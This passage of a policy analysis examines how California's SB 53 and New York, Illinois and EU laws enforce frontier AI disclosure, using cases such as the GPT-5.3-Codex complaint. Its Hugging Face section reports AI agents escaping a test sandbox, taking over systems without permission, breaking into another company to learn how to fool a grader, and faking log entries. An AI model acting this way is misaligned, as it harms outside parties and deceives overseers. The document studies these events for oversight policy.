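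Section 22757.15 penalizes only large frontier developers. A smaller one, such as a company with $400 million in revenue that trains a model above the threshold, must still report incidents and publish the basic facts about the model. But unless the state can use another law against it, its duty has the same defect as best mode, because there is no penalty for violating it.

The Office of Emergency Services receives the confidential reports but cannot sue. The office may share incident reports and whistleblowers' reports with other state agencies, according to the statutory text on Counsel Stack, a legal database. The provision that allows this does not mention the summaries on internal use, and the office must limit access to those summaries to staff with a specific need to know. It is therefore unclear whether the Attorney General would see a suspiciously thin summary without already having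 a reason to ask for it.

There are good reasons for the secrecy. Business groups warned legislators that criminals and foreign governments would want the summaries, and a detailed account of a model's dangerous abilities could help someone misuse it. But the secrecy also keeps outside experts from noticing when a summary doesn't make sense. ARI concludes that SB 53 has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's own suspicions.

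When a developer redacts a published document, it must describe what it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years. This would help once a case had begun, because the Attorney General could demand the full version in court. Under SB 1047, the Attorney General could have asked for the unredacted records without suing.

### Who counts as a whistleblower

Only a developer's own staff are likely to know that it left something out of a confidential summary, so enforcement depends heavily on whether they can safely tell the state. SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report that the company has broken the law, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also let these employees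 raise concerns anonymously inside the company, and update them every month on how the company is responding.

The San Francisco Public Press, a local news outlet, compared these rules with whistleblower laws for the aviation, car and rail industries and found SB 53 weaker on every measure. It reports that the other laws protect contractors and all employees, and let them report any safety hazard. Under SB 53, an employee needs reasonable cause to believe that there is a danger or a breach, but doesn't have to wait for a catastrophe or prove that one would have happened. The outlet therefore overstates the law's limits when it claims that SB 53 protects people only after someone has been hurt.

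Staff outside the safety team also have some protection. An older California law protects employees in general when they report violations of the law to the government. An engineer could probably rely on that law if she reported that her employer had lied about its framework. She would have much less protection if she reported a frightening test result that didn't involve a violation of the law.

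The most damaging gap is the exclusion of contractors, who the Assembly committee notes include auditors and red-teamers, people who attack a model to find its weaknesses. They are among the few outsiders who see how an unreleased model behaves, and a developer can end their contracts if they talk. Staff may also stay quiet for fear of losing money. William Saunders, who left OpenAI in 2024, told Congress that departing employees would lose all their equity unless they signed an agreement not to criticize the company. According to the Public Press, SB 53 protects salaries and benefits but doesn't mention taking back equity.

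### What the bill lost

In July 2025, Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* presented a stronger version of SB 53. That version followed the "trust, but verify" approach of the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Newsom had commissioned after his veto. By the time the Assembly committee reviewed the bill on September 11, amendments had removed much of the verification.

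| Provision | Earlier version | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Required from 2030 | None |
| Changing who is covered | The Attorney General, by regulation | The legislature, after advice from the Department of Technology |
| Revenue of a large developer | Over $100 million | Over $500 million |
| Protected whistleblowers | Included contractors | Only employees who handle the risk of critical safety incidents |
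| Risk assessments for internal use | Public | Confidential summaries |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million |

It isn't clear who asked for each change. Legislators rewrote the whistleblower rules between September 2 and 5, and when the Public Press later asked Wiener why, he said he could not recall the details. Sunny Gandhi of Encode, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, said AI companies had pressed Wiener's team about the harm insiders could do by revealing trade secrets. Gandhi defended the narrower rules as a balance, because protecting more people might lead more of them to use the law unfairly against a company.

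Anthropic supported the final version of SB 53. In a letter quoted in the committee's analysis, it argued that the bill would legally require practices that it and other leading developers already followed, without the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. Without such requirements, it argued, developers might cut back their safety work and disclosures to keep up with competitors. This is a strong argument for making voluntary promises binding but a weaker one for removing audits, because a company that keeps its promises is at a disadvantage if its rivals can secretly break theirs.

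*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, gives a different reason to start with disclosure. AI changes so quickly that detailed rules may soon be wrong, but waiting for certainty could leave the public exposed. Disclosure produces evidence that legislators can use to write better rules later. The report also says California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models. If developers' accounts are incomplete and nobody can tell, the state will base those later rules on bad evidence.

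Business groups wanted an even weaker law. They called a $1 million penalty excessive for a paperwork error and asked for at least 60 days to correct mistakes before facing a penalty. Letting developers correct a late filing would do little harm. But if the grace period also covered concealed information, a developer could stay silent until the state found out and then disclose without paying anything, much as sponsors of clinical trials can.

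The audits would not have begun until 2030, so removing them has not yet changed what anyone checks. Illinois has since adopted an audit requirement, and California may still do so. In November, the governor's press release *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight. In December, PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026) reported that state lawmakers wanted to place independent safety auditors inside the companies.

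### The computing threshold

SB 53 counts the computing used for a model's original training and for later changes to it. PolicyRisk, a website that summarizes legislation, notes that this includes fine-tuning, which adapts a trained model to particular tasks. The count also includes reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results. If a developer uses 8 × 10²⁵ operations for the original training and another 3 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning, the total of 1.1 × 10²⁶ puts the model above the threshold, although neither stage would have reached it alone.

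Most of the duties don't apply to a developer's models below the threshold. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company had released that year used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, in many cases considerably fewer. Some of these models had advanced the frontier of AI capabilities.

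If so, SB 53 does not require transparency reports or incident reports for most of Anthropic's 2026 models. The law only encourages developers to report incidents involving models below the threshold. Anthropic told legislators in 2025 that it already published detailed reports on its models, and it can keep doing so, but for most of its new models this would be the kind of voluntary practice that SB 53 was supposed to replace.

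Anthropic is probably still covered. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov points out that Kaplan's statement is consistent with the company's largest models being above the threshold. Another participant cites an Anthropic employee's clarification that the figures include training after the first stage, so they seem roughly comparable to the statute's measure.

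Outsiders also have difficulty telling which models the law covers. Nesov had estimated from hardware and prices that Anthropic's Opus 4 models took 3 × 10²⁶ operations, three times the threshold. After Kaplan's statement, he concluded that several of these models were probably below the threshold. If someone found no transparency report for such a model, they could not tell whether the developer had broken the law or never owed a report. Missing bias audits in New York City are ambiguous in the same way.

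Lawmakers had reason to expect the threshold to go out of date. The Assembly committee warned that as training became more efficient, a developer might need less computing to build a model capable of catastrophic harm. ETO AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the act, includes the legislature's finding that models behind the frontier might pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation. Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 partly because it did not cover smaller models that might be equally dangerous, but he later signed SB 53 with the same computing threshold.

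The California Department of Technology must review the definitions every year. It accepted public comments until June 1, 2026, according to its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, and its first recommendations are due by January 1, 2027. Under Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, the department must aim for definitions that people other than the developer can verify. The legislature would then have to pass a bill to change the definitions.

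The earlier version would have let the Attorney General adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation. That would have been faster than amending the statute, but an official can also use such a power to narrow who a law covers, as the Treasury did with company ownership reports.

A lower threshold would cover more models at once, but efficiency gains would eventually undermine it too. The department may instead recommend defining frontier models by what they can do. This would match the danger more closely, but outsiders would find it harder to check, because the developer runs the tests that would decide whether the law applied. Another possible measure is pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers use it to set limits on their own progress. But pretraining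 loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, which teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems, so a model could become more dangerous without its pretraining loss changing.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken its own framework by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in February 2026. OpenAI disputes the allegation (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

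OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said the model was the company's first to reach the "high" risk category for cybersecurity. OpenAI's framework calls for special safeguards at that level to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI appeared to have released the model without those safeguards.

OpenAI denied breaking the law. It said the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cybersecurity risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. According to the company, GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy. OpenAI admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified it in the safety report published with the model. It also said it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests and its own experts'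 judgment.

Critics rejected both parts of this defense. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, said the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not rule out long-range autonomy, because an earlier, less capable OpenAI model already led the world on measures of how well models complete tasks independently. It added that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

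The last point is the most persuasive. OpenAI wrote the rule and could have changed it openly. If a developer can wait until a new model is ready to release before explaining what its framework means, it can choose whichever meaning allows the release. Courts often read an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, but SB 53 doesn't specify whether they should read a framework the same way. A developer might therefore be safer making vague promises than precise ones.

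Because OpenAI had published its framework, an outside group, the Midas Project, could compare it with what the company said about the new model, much as the road safety regulator compared Cruise's report with the video. But the group could not examine the internal evidence behind OpenAI's conclusion about autonomy. The Attorney General could seek that evidence, but the office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating. People who report a suspected breach may therefore never learn whether the state cleared the company or did nothing.

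## The 2026 Hugging Face break-in: a serious incident that did not have to be reported

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, to look for ways to cheat on the test. California's SB 53 gives frontier developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, but state officials concluded that the break-in did not qualify as one. Most of the details became public because Hugging Face announced the break-in and OpenAI chose to explain its part in it.

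### Who knew what, and when

The test measured how well models could hack, so OpenAI ran it without some of the safeguards its public products have. The two models in the test were GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale, and an unreleased research model, which did most of the damage. Most of the dates below come from a technical report and a blog post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which OpenAI published on the same day.

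| Date in 2026 | Who learned something | What they learned |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team inside OpenAI | An agent was using an unauthorized message board, and agents had reached the internet without permission |
| June 27 | OpenAI's on-call security staff | Agents in a hacking test were probing the company's research network; the staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
| July 5 | OpenAI's incident responders | Agents had gained administrator control of an internal service; OpenAI repaired it and resumed testing on July 7 |
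| Mid-July | Hugging Face | An autonomous AI system had broken into part of its infrastructure |
| July 16 | The public | Hugging Face announced the break-in |
| July 19 and 20 | OpenAI's security staff | An alert led them to evidence that their own agents were responsible, and they told Hugging Face |
| July 21 | The public | OpenAI announced that its models had done it |
| Early August | The public | OpenAI told a security conference that its agents had used unauthorized message boards since May |
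| August 26 | The public | OpenAI's technical report described the earlier warnings |

By the time the agents compromised Hugging Face's systems, between July 11 and July 13, OpenAI had received three warnings, but they had gone to different people. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for the July 5 response did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered, although a team had seen it in use in late May. The company concedes that, in hindsight, some of the early signals could have prompted an earlier response. Cruise had a similar problem when a paralegal who knew nothing about the dragging wrote its crash report. SB 53's deadline runs from the day a developer discovers an incident, and that date may depend on whose knowledge counts as the developer's.

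More incidents came to light later. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed cases in which their models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. It also reports that Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, which OpenAI had not disclosed, and that SB 53 did not cover these incidents either.

### The four kinds of critical safety incident

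SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident, and New York and Illinois have adopted the same definition. Arnold and Llerena (2026) compared that definition with what the public knew in July about the Hugging Face break-in, in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*.

| Kind of incident | Does the break-in fit? |
|---|---|
| Someone accesses, changes or steals a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), and this causes death or injury | No |
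| A catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm | No, because the damage was nowhere near 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion |
| A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury | No, because OpenAI lost control but nobody was hurt |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Disputed |

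A developer's agents could therefore break into a dozen companies without it counting as a reportable loss of control, as long as nobody was physically injured. The only remaining row is the last one, which requires all of its conditions to hold at once.

The condition about tests is the easiest to meet. The law's exclusion covers tests designed to make a model deceive its developer, whereas OpenAI was testing whether its models could hack. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* overstates the exclusion when it reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

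Arnold and Llerena were less sure about deception. The agents might just have used every available means of solving the problem, and nobody outside OpenAI yet knew whether they had tried to hide what they were doing. In August, investigators at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, provided better evidence. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that at least 20 percent of the agents they studied showed a clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions. About 7 percent of the records contained faked entries. The fakes the investigators found were small trials, and the agents wanted to fool an automated grader, not OpenAI's staff. But the grader belonged to OpenAI and the agents expected it to check for cheating, so a court could reasonably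 treat this as deceiving the developer.

Arnold and Llerena thought increased catastrophic risk would be the hardest condition to prove. The break-in did limited financial harm, and almost any improvement in a model's abilities adds some risk. However, OpenAI's technical report describes the episode as the first known unauthorized attack by a group of AI agents and a critical shift in the security landscape. If agents can break into a technology company without being asked, the chance that they will one day do $1 billion of damage has arguably risen. The break-in may well have met all the conditions, but OpenAI had a defensible reason to think it did not.

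The deadline makes such a definition harder to apply. OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in on July 20, so a report would have been due by August 4, about three weeks before the investigators published their evidence of deception. Arnold and Llerena object that developers must know whether an incident involved deception or increased risk before they have to report it, even though reporting is meant to help people find that out.

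Even if OpenAI had been obliged to report, it would not have had to reveal much. Arnold and Llerena note that the state laws require little more than the date and a brief summary. OpenAI disclosed more than that in its public announcement on July 21.

### Why the state wants a narrow rule

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told an Assembly hearing on August 10 that the attack "did not meet the threshold". A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that legislators had not meant developers to report every cyberattack that involves an AI company.

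The spokesperson has a point, since tricking an AI company's accountant out of a password reveals nothing about the company's models. But the company's own models carried out this attack. Legislators could require developers to report attacks by their models without making them report every attack they suffer. The state would probably not receive too many reports. Even if OpenAI had reported each of the more than 80 losses of control it has since admitted to, the total would be far below the 552 chemical risk reports that EPA receives in an average year.

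An OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, according to KQED. But OpenAI could choose what to tell them, and rivals with similar incidents could tell them nothing.

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". A lack of incident reports from a developer is as hard to interpret as a missing bias audit in New York.

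Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, defended it to KQED in July as a strong law that still needed work. He later told Mission Local that SB 1047, his earlier bill that Newsom vetoed, would have covered the break-in. Nathan Calvin of Encode argued that mandatory audits would also have begun under SB 1047. Newsom's office replied that SB 53 was designed to be updated as threats changed. Wiener was running for Congress and had an interest in being proved right about the veto. Still, an outside auditor might have noticed the warnings in May and June if the audit had covered the security of internal tests.

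### How the facts came out

Hugging Face knew it was a victim and had its own records of the attack. It announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI system had carried out the intrusion from start to finish. When OpenAI got in touch on July 20, Hugging Face's investigators had already found the address of one of OpenAI's servers, so OpenAI would have struggled to keep its role secret. A developer has much more choice about whether to disclose when its agent escapes and does nothing an outsider would notice.

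OpenAI's first public account was short. Fortune (2026) reported on July 24 that AI executives were demanding more details, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had avoided journalists' questions the day before. At the end of July, Hugging Face published a 23-page report, while OpenAI added seven bullet points to its original post (Fortune, 2026).

OpenAI's technical report of August 26 was much fuller and included embarrassing facts, such as the June 27 decision to let the test continue. But it concentrated on technical lessons. The company said it was still reviewing how it responds when models misbehave in training and testing, so the report did not explain why the late-May warning never reached the people who needed it.

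### What METR could and could not check

No law required OpenAI to let outside investigators in. OpenAI first planned to give Wijk and colleagues two days at its offices but gave them six, and it answered many of their requests for data. They read about 1,300 transcripts, which record what individual agents thought and did, and about 1.2 million entries from the message board. They took no payment from OpenAI but used about $400,000 worth of its computing services.

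Wijk and colleagues found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. They also corrected part of OpenAI's first account, which said in July that the models broke in to get the test's solutions (OpenAI, 2026). Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents broke in mainly to learn how the grader worked so that they could fool it.

The investigators could also check whether OpenAI had left out relevant transcripts. They picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95 percent of the activity on the board. If OpenAI had held back many of those transcripts, the investigators would have found messages with no matching transcript. Outsiders can rarely test whether a disclosure is complete, because they need two separate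 records of the same events. OpenAI supplied both records here, so the test would not have detected careful removal of the same events from each.

The investigators also had too much material to read themselves. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyze it, although that model had taken part in the attack. They caught it making mistakes and could not rule out that it had misled them.

OpenAI's terms were a more serious limitation:

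| Subject | What the investigators could examine |
|---|---|
| Dates | June 26 to July 13, which left out the events of May and the agents' attack on OpenAI's own network on July 19 |
| The agents | Their instructions, actions, reasoning and cooperation |
| The company | Not the effectiveness of its safeguards, the extent of the security breach, or the quality of its investigation and planned repairs |
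| The main model | Its transcripts, but they could not run the model |
| Publication | OpenAI could remove non-public information, and the investigators could say whether anything important was missing |

OpenAI used its right to remove information and withheld some context about how it had trained and used the main model. The investigators said that nothing important to their conclusions was missing apart from the removals they had marked.

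Under these terms, the investigators could establish a lot about the agents but very little about OpenAI's conduct. Calvin praised their work but said it left open what OpenAI knew and when. SB 53 requires the company to follow its own safety framework, and the Attorney General would need this information to decide whether it had. According to The Decoder, METR has called for broader investigations that trace such agent behavior to its causes in training, and acknowledges that they could take weeks or months.

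### California's lawsuit

Attorney General Rob Bonta could demand the information that OpenAI had kept out of METR's investigation. He announced a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on September 30 (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued OpenAI in San Francisco on November 16.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and, in the weeks before the attack, ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. It calls the break-in "entirely foreseeable". It also alleges that the company misled the public by promising secure test environments and robust monitoring.

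According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. This number is hard to interpret without knowing what OpenAI counted. Some cases may have been attacks on outside systems, and others an agent opening a web page it was not supposed to see. The state says OpenAI refused to provide detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. Instead, it allegedly sent the office public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. If that is accurate, the state learned through its subpoena that the problem was much larger than the public knew, but not how serious it was.

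The title page cites California's unfair competition law and a statute on public nuisances, which are conditions that endanger the community and that a court can order someone to end. It does not cite SB 53, but SB 53 could still play a part in the case because the unfair competition law lets the state sue over business practices that another statute makes unlawful. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary, says the complaint accuses OpenAI of failing to do monitoring that its own Preparedness Framework called for. If OpenAI made that commitment in the framework it published under SB 53, breaking it could also violate SB 53.

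It would have been awkward for Bonta to claim that OpenAI broke the law by not reporting the break-in, since another state office had already said the company did not have to report it. The older laws let him challenge OpenAI's safeguards and public assurances instead. As in the *Macquarie* case, it is easier to sue a company for a misleading statement than for silence.

The penalties may be smaller than under SB 53. Headwaters Wire reports that the state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, compared with SB 53's maximum of $1 million. The suit names two OpenAI organizations, so the total would be $400,000 if a court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by each organization. The total could be far larger if the court counted violations another way, such as by the number of people OpenAI misled. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models could matter more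 to the company than a fine.

On the day of the filing, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reported that the news site CyberScoop had asked OpenAI for comment, but the article contained no reply. OpenAI's August report suggests how the company might defend itself. It says that the agents' actions were unintended, and that they defeated several layers of security, designed for the threats OpenAI understood at the time, partly by finding flaws that nobody knew about. This is a reasonable answer to the claim that OpenAI should have foreseen the exact attack, but a less convincing explanation for resuming the tests on July 7, after agents had reached the internet in May and taken over an internal service in June.

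The lawsuit could discourage other developers from being as open as OpenAI was in August. Headwaters Wire reports that the complaint cites the 1,200 agents on the message board and the 700 that joined the attack, which match the figures from the investigation OpenAI voluntarily allowed. A competitor might conclude that it is safer to keep investigators out and publish less. Arnold and Llerena warned in July that, under voluntary reporting, companies that share more information face more scrutiny than those that share less. Mandatory reporting would reduce this disadvantage, provided the state could detect companies that did not report.

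### OpenAI asks for a stronger law

On August 21, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against a year earlier. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reports that the company wanted the law to require developers to monitor new models during training and testing for serious incidents, such as a model breaking into computer systems or obtaining confidential information. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

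Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such rules could act as a "moat" by imposing costs that smaller competitors cannot afford. He added that the protections might still be necessary. OpenAI had told Newsom in 2025 that it opposed extra state requirements, partly because young companies would struggle to pay for them.

The moat theory is weaker than it looks, because SB 53's heaviest duties apply only to large developers. Start-ups would bear the new costs only if legislators also lowered the revenue threshold. OpenAI had a simpler commercial reason to want the change. It was already paying for stricter security, which it said had caused great cost and delay to its research, and a legal requirement would make its large rivals pay too. It also had an obvious interest in appearing responsible a month after the break-in. These motives do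 not make the proposal a bad one. Better monitoring might have stopped the agents in June, but the state would not learn about incidents from monitoring alone, so legislators would also need to require developers to report what they find.

Arnold and Llerena proposed requiring developers to report events that are unexpected, that reveal advanced abilities in fields such as biology and hacking, or that expose failures of safety or security, whether or not anyone has been hurt. The break-in would qualify on all of these grounds. Under their proposal, a company could send a brief notice first and a full account later, so that reporting would not distract it during an emergency. Officials could investigate incidents and adjust the rules as they learn which ones matter.

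OpenAI made its request ten days before the end of the legislative session, which left little time for a new bill. At the end of August, the legislature passed SB 813, on independent testing of AI models. According to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026), the bill requires a state agency to certify, by January 2028, organizations that can test frontier models before release. That could give California more people able to check a developer's claims. But a test before release would not have examined the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, because OpenAI never intended to release it.

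## New York, Illinois, the European Union and Washington: other ways to enforce AI disclosure

OpenAI could choose how much of the Hugging Face break-in outside investigators saw, because SB 53 gives no auditor or inspector a right to look. Other governments have tried to fill this gap. New York will keep a public register of large developers from January 2027, and Illinois will require annual audits from 2028. The European Commission has been able to demand documents and test models since August 2026, while the White House has relied on voluntary promises.

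### New York's register and 72-hour deadline

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. Legislators have since replaced its text with one much closer to California's SB 53. The new version, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, uses SB 53's size thresholds and definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident.

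Lawyers and researchers disagree about how similar New York's law is to California's. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* calls the required safety frameworks identical. Kodama and Chen (2026), in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, think New York requires more detail. The frameworks must cover the same topics, but New York's law requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each one. The Attorney General could use that phrase to argue that a developer who writes only a few vague sentences has broken the law.

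A developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours in New York and within 15 days in California. New York's 72 hours can start as soon as the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so the developer can't gain time by delaying a formal conclusion. But the event must still fit the definition of a critical safety incident, and the Hugging Face break-in might have gone unreported in New York too. The deadline also depends on facts the developer has actually learned, so a developer that never reads its agents' logs could say that it had learned nothing. Chemical companies, by contrast, count as knowing what a prudent person in their position would know.

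New York's main addition is the register. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state until it has filed a statement naming its main owners and the people who will answer officials' questions. The state will publish a list of the companies that have filed, so the public will at least know which AI companies accept that the law covers them. New York City has no such list for its hiring law. A company missing from the state's list could still say that it had never trained a model above the computing threshold, and outsiders would struggle to prove otherwise.

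Registration resembles a licence, except that the registration rules don't let officials refuse or revoke it. After a hearing, officials can fine an unregistered company $1,000 a day. That comes to $365,000 a year, less than 0.1% of the revenue threshold for a "large" developer.

The register belongs to the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), part of the state's Department of Financial Services. DIGIT hired its first full-time employee, the technology lawyer Marc Gilman, in September (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). In November, Attorney General Letitia James created a unit to enforce the state's AI laws (StateScoop, *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement*, 2026). She was still recruiting its staff when EconoTimes reported on the unit (*New York Attorney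 General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). Both teams are starting late, but DIGIT should be less likely to run short of money than the agencies that handled chemical reports and hiring audits, because large developers must pay its running costs.

Developers will also send DIGIT confidential summaries of the risks from internal use, and DIGIT must consider passing them to the Attorney General. California's law doesn't clearly allow its emergency office to pass them on. A developer that wants to send summaries less often than every three months needs DIGIT's agreement, whereas in California it only has to tell the state. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes sharing such reports among states through a secure platform that financial regulators already use.

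DIGIT can also write rules that require more reporting. If the first summaries are a few vague paragraphs, it could probably specify the facts they must contain without a new statute. Unlike the Treasury under the company ownership law, DIGIT has no broad power to grant exemptions.

Only the Attorney General can sue over the Act's other duties. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A developer that concealed five incidents could owe up to $13 million if a court counted each as a separate violation. As in California, these fines apply only to large developers.

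The RAISE Act has no whistleblower provisions. In *Toward a Federal Framework*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, regards their removal from an earlier version as a missed opportunity. Their removal matters less than it seems to, because section 740 of New York's Labor Law already protects employees, and many contractors, who report a violation of the law or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. SB 53's whistleblower protections, by contrast, do not cover contractors. Spangler reports that James's office has also publicized a portal where technology workers can report dangerous AI development.

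In late October, two New York legislators introduced a stronger bill, RAISE Act 2.0. According to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026), developers would have to report significant increases in a model's risk within 72 hours. Current state laws require reports only after an incident, at a release or in a quarterly summary, so the bill would come much closer to a duty to report dangerous capabilities. State-licensed examiners would check companies' risk assessments, and the Attorney General could ask a court to halt dangerous activity. But legislators would need to define a significant increase, or developers would face the same uncertainty that chemical companies complain of with "substantial risk".

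### Annual audits in Illinois

Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, on July 6, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Registration and incident reporting begin in January 2027, and the audit requirement starts a year later. Legislators in New York and California had considered requiring audits but dropped the idea. CSIS describes the opposition in New York as fierce.

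The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large developer to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor must have access to technical experts in frontier model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. But the developer chooses the auditor and can pick a different one each year, so an auditor who wants repeat business has a reason to be lenient.

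The developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of everything it publishes under the law. The developer can require the auditor to read them on its premises and forbid notes or copies. These limits protect trade secrets, but they make it harder for the auditor to compare documents or prove later what they contained. The auditor will still have firmer rights than METR's investigators had at OpenAI, and must assess the developer's internal controls, which those investigators were not allowed to examine.

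An audit can catch breaches that the public can't detect by reading a published framework. Suppose a developer's framework promises quarterly tests of whether its internal models can help with biological weapons, and the developer skips two of them in a year. The public would see only what the framework promised, but an auditor who asked for all four sets of results and received two would know that the developer had broken the promise.

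The audit is narrow, however. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, explains that auditors check whether companies comply with their own standards, so a developer with weak standards can pass. The Act also doesn't explicitly let auditors test the models. The required audit covers only the section on frameworks, public reports and internal-use summaries. Incident reporting is in another section, so the auditor doesn't have to check whether the developer reported every incident. The auditor might still come across a concealed incident, because the framework must explain how the developer identifies and responds to incidents.

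The auditor's report must state whether the developer substantially complied, and must describe and explain any material deviations. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. Those officials can ask for access to the report, but the developer can still redact trade secrets and security details, so the officials might need a subpoena to read the most important passage. The developer must keep the full report for as long as it offers the model, plus five years, so the evidence should still exist if officials ask for it.

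Under the audit rules, a bad audit has no automatic consequence, and the developer doesn't have to follow the auditor's recommendations or stop using a model. The Attorney General can use the findings to support a case. Nobody else can sue under the Act, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The maximum fines are the same as in New York, according to Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to governments.

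Developers may worry more about how others use the audit findings. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) warns that audit reports could become "roadmaps for regulators" and evidence in litigation. Customers or investors could also read that a company had broken its own safety promises. That gives developers more reason to keep their promises, but also a reason to promise less. Cooley advises companies to review the role of legal privilege in audits, which suggests that some may try to keep part of the evidence confidential.

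Illinois also requires developers to send incident reports to both the emergency agency and the Attorney General within 72 hours. The Attorney General, the official who can sue, will therefore not have to wait for another office to pass on a report. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) adds that safety staff can use the Attorney General's existing hotline for workers.

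### What the European Commission can demand

The European Union's AI Act covers more models than the state laws. Its main safety duties apply to models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, unless the regulator grants a waiver. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, can also designate smaller ones. Epoch AI, a research group cited by CSIS, estimated that only three of the models it tracked exceeded 10²⁶ operations in May 2026, while about fifteen fell between the two thresholds. Outsiders' estimates can be badly wrong, but Anthropic's disclosure about its 2026 models also suggests the American threshold misses many important models.

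The AI Act states these duties broadly, and a voluntary Code of Practice fills in the details. Kodama and Chen list OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the companies that signed it. Companies that declined, such as Meta, must show that they comply with the Act in some other way and may face more requests for information.

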